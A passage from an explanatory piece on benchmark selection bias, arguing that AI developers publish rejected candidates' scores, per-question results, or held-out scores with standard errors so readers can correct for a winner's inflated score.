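The same announcement could therefore describe a solid improvement or a slight decline. The number matters because readers can use it to estimate how far the winner stood above the other candidates. If the developer published the rejected candidates' scores, readers would know their average, could roughly estimate their real spread, and could use shrinkage or the zoom correction.

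Results for each question would also show how much noise the candidates share. Readers could then estimate the effective number of candidates, calculate paired standard errors, or apply the bootstrap correction that Xu and colleagues used on leaderboards. For eight candidates and 500 questions, the results would be a table of 4,000 right-or-wrong marks, which the developer could publish without revealing the questions or anything about how it built the models.

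Developers may not want to publish the scores of failed experiments, and it is not always clear what counts as a candidate. Ai2 made choices at many stages and on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so no single number describes its selection. A held-out score avoids both problems because it is valid regardless of how many candidates there were or what they scored. Hu and Tang recommend that studies of self-improving systems report a held-out score, with its standard error, next to the score used for selection. For a model release, the developer would test the old and new versions on the same held-out questions and state that it had not used those questions for any earlier choice.
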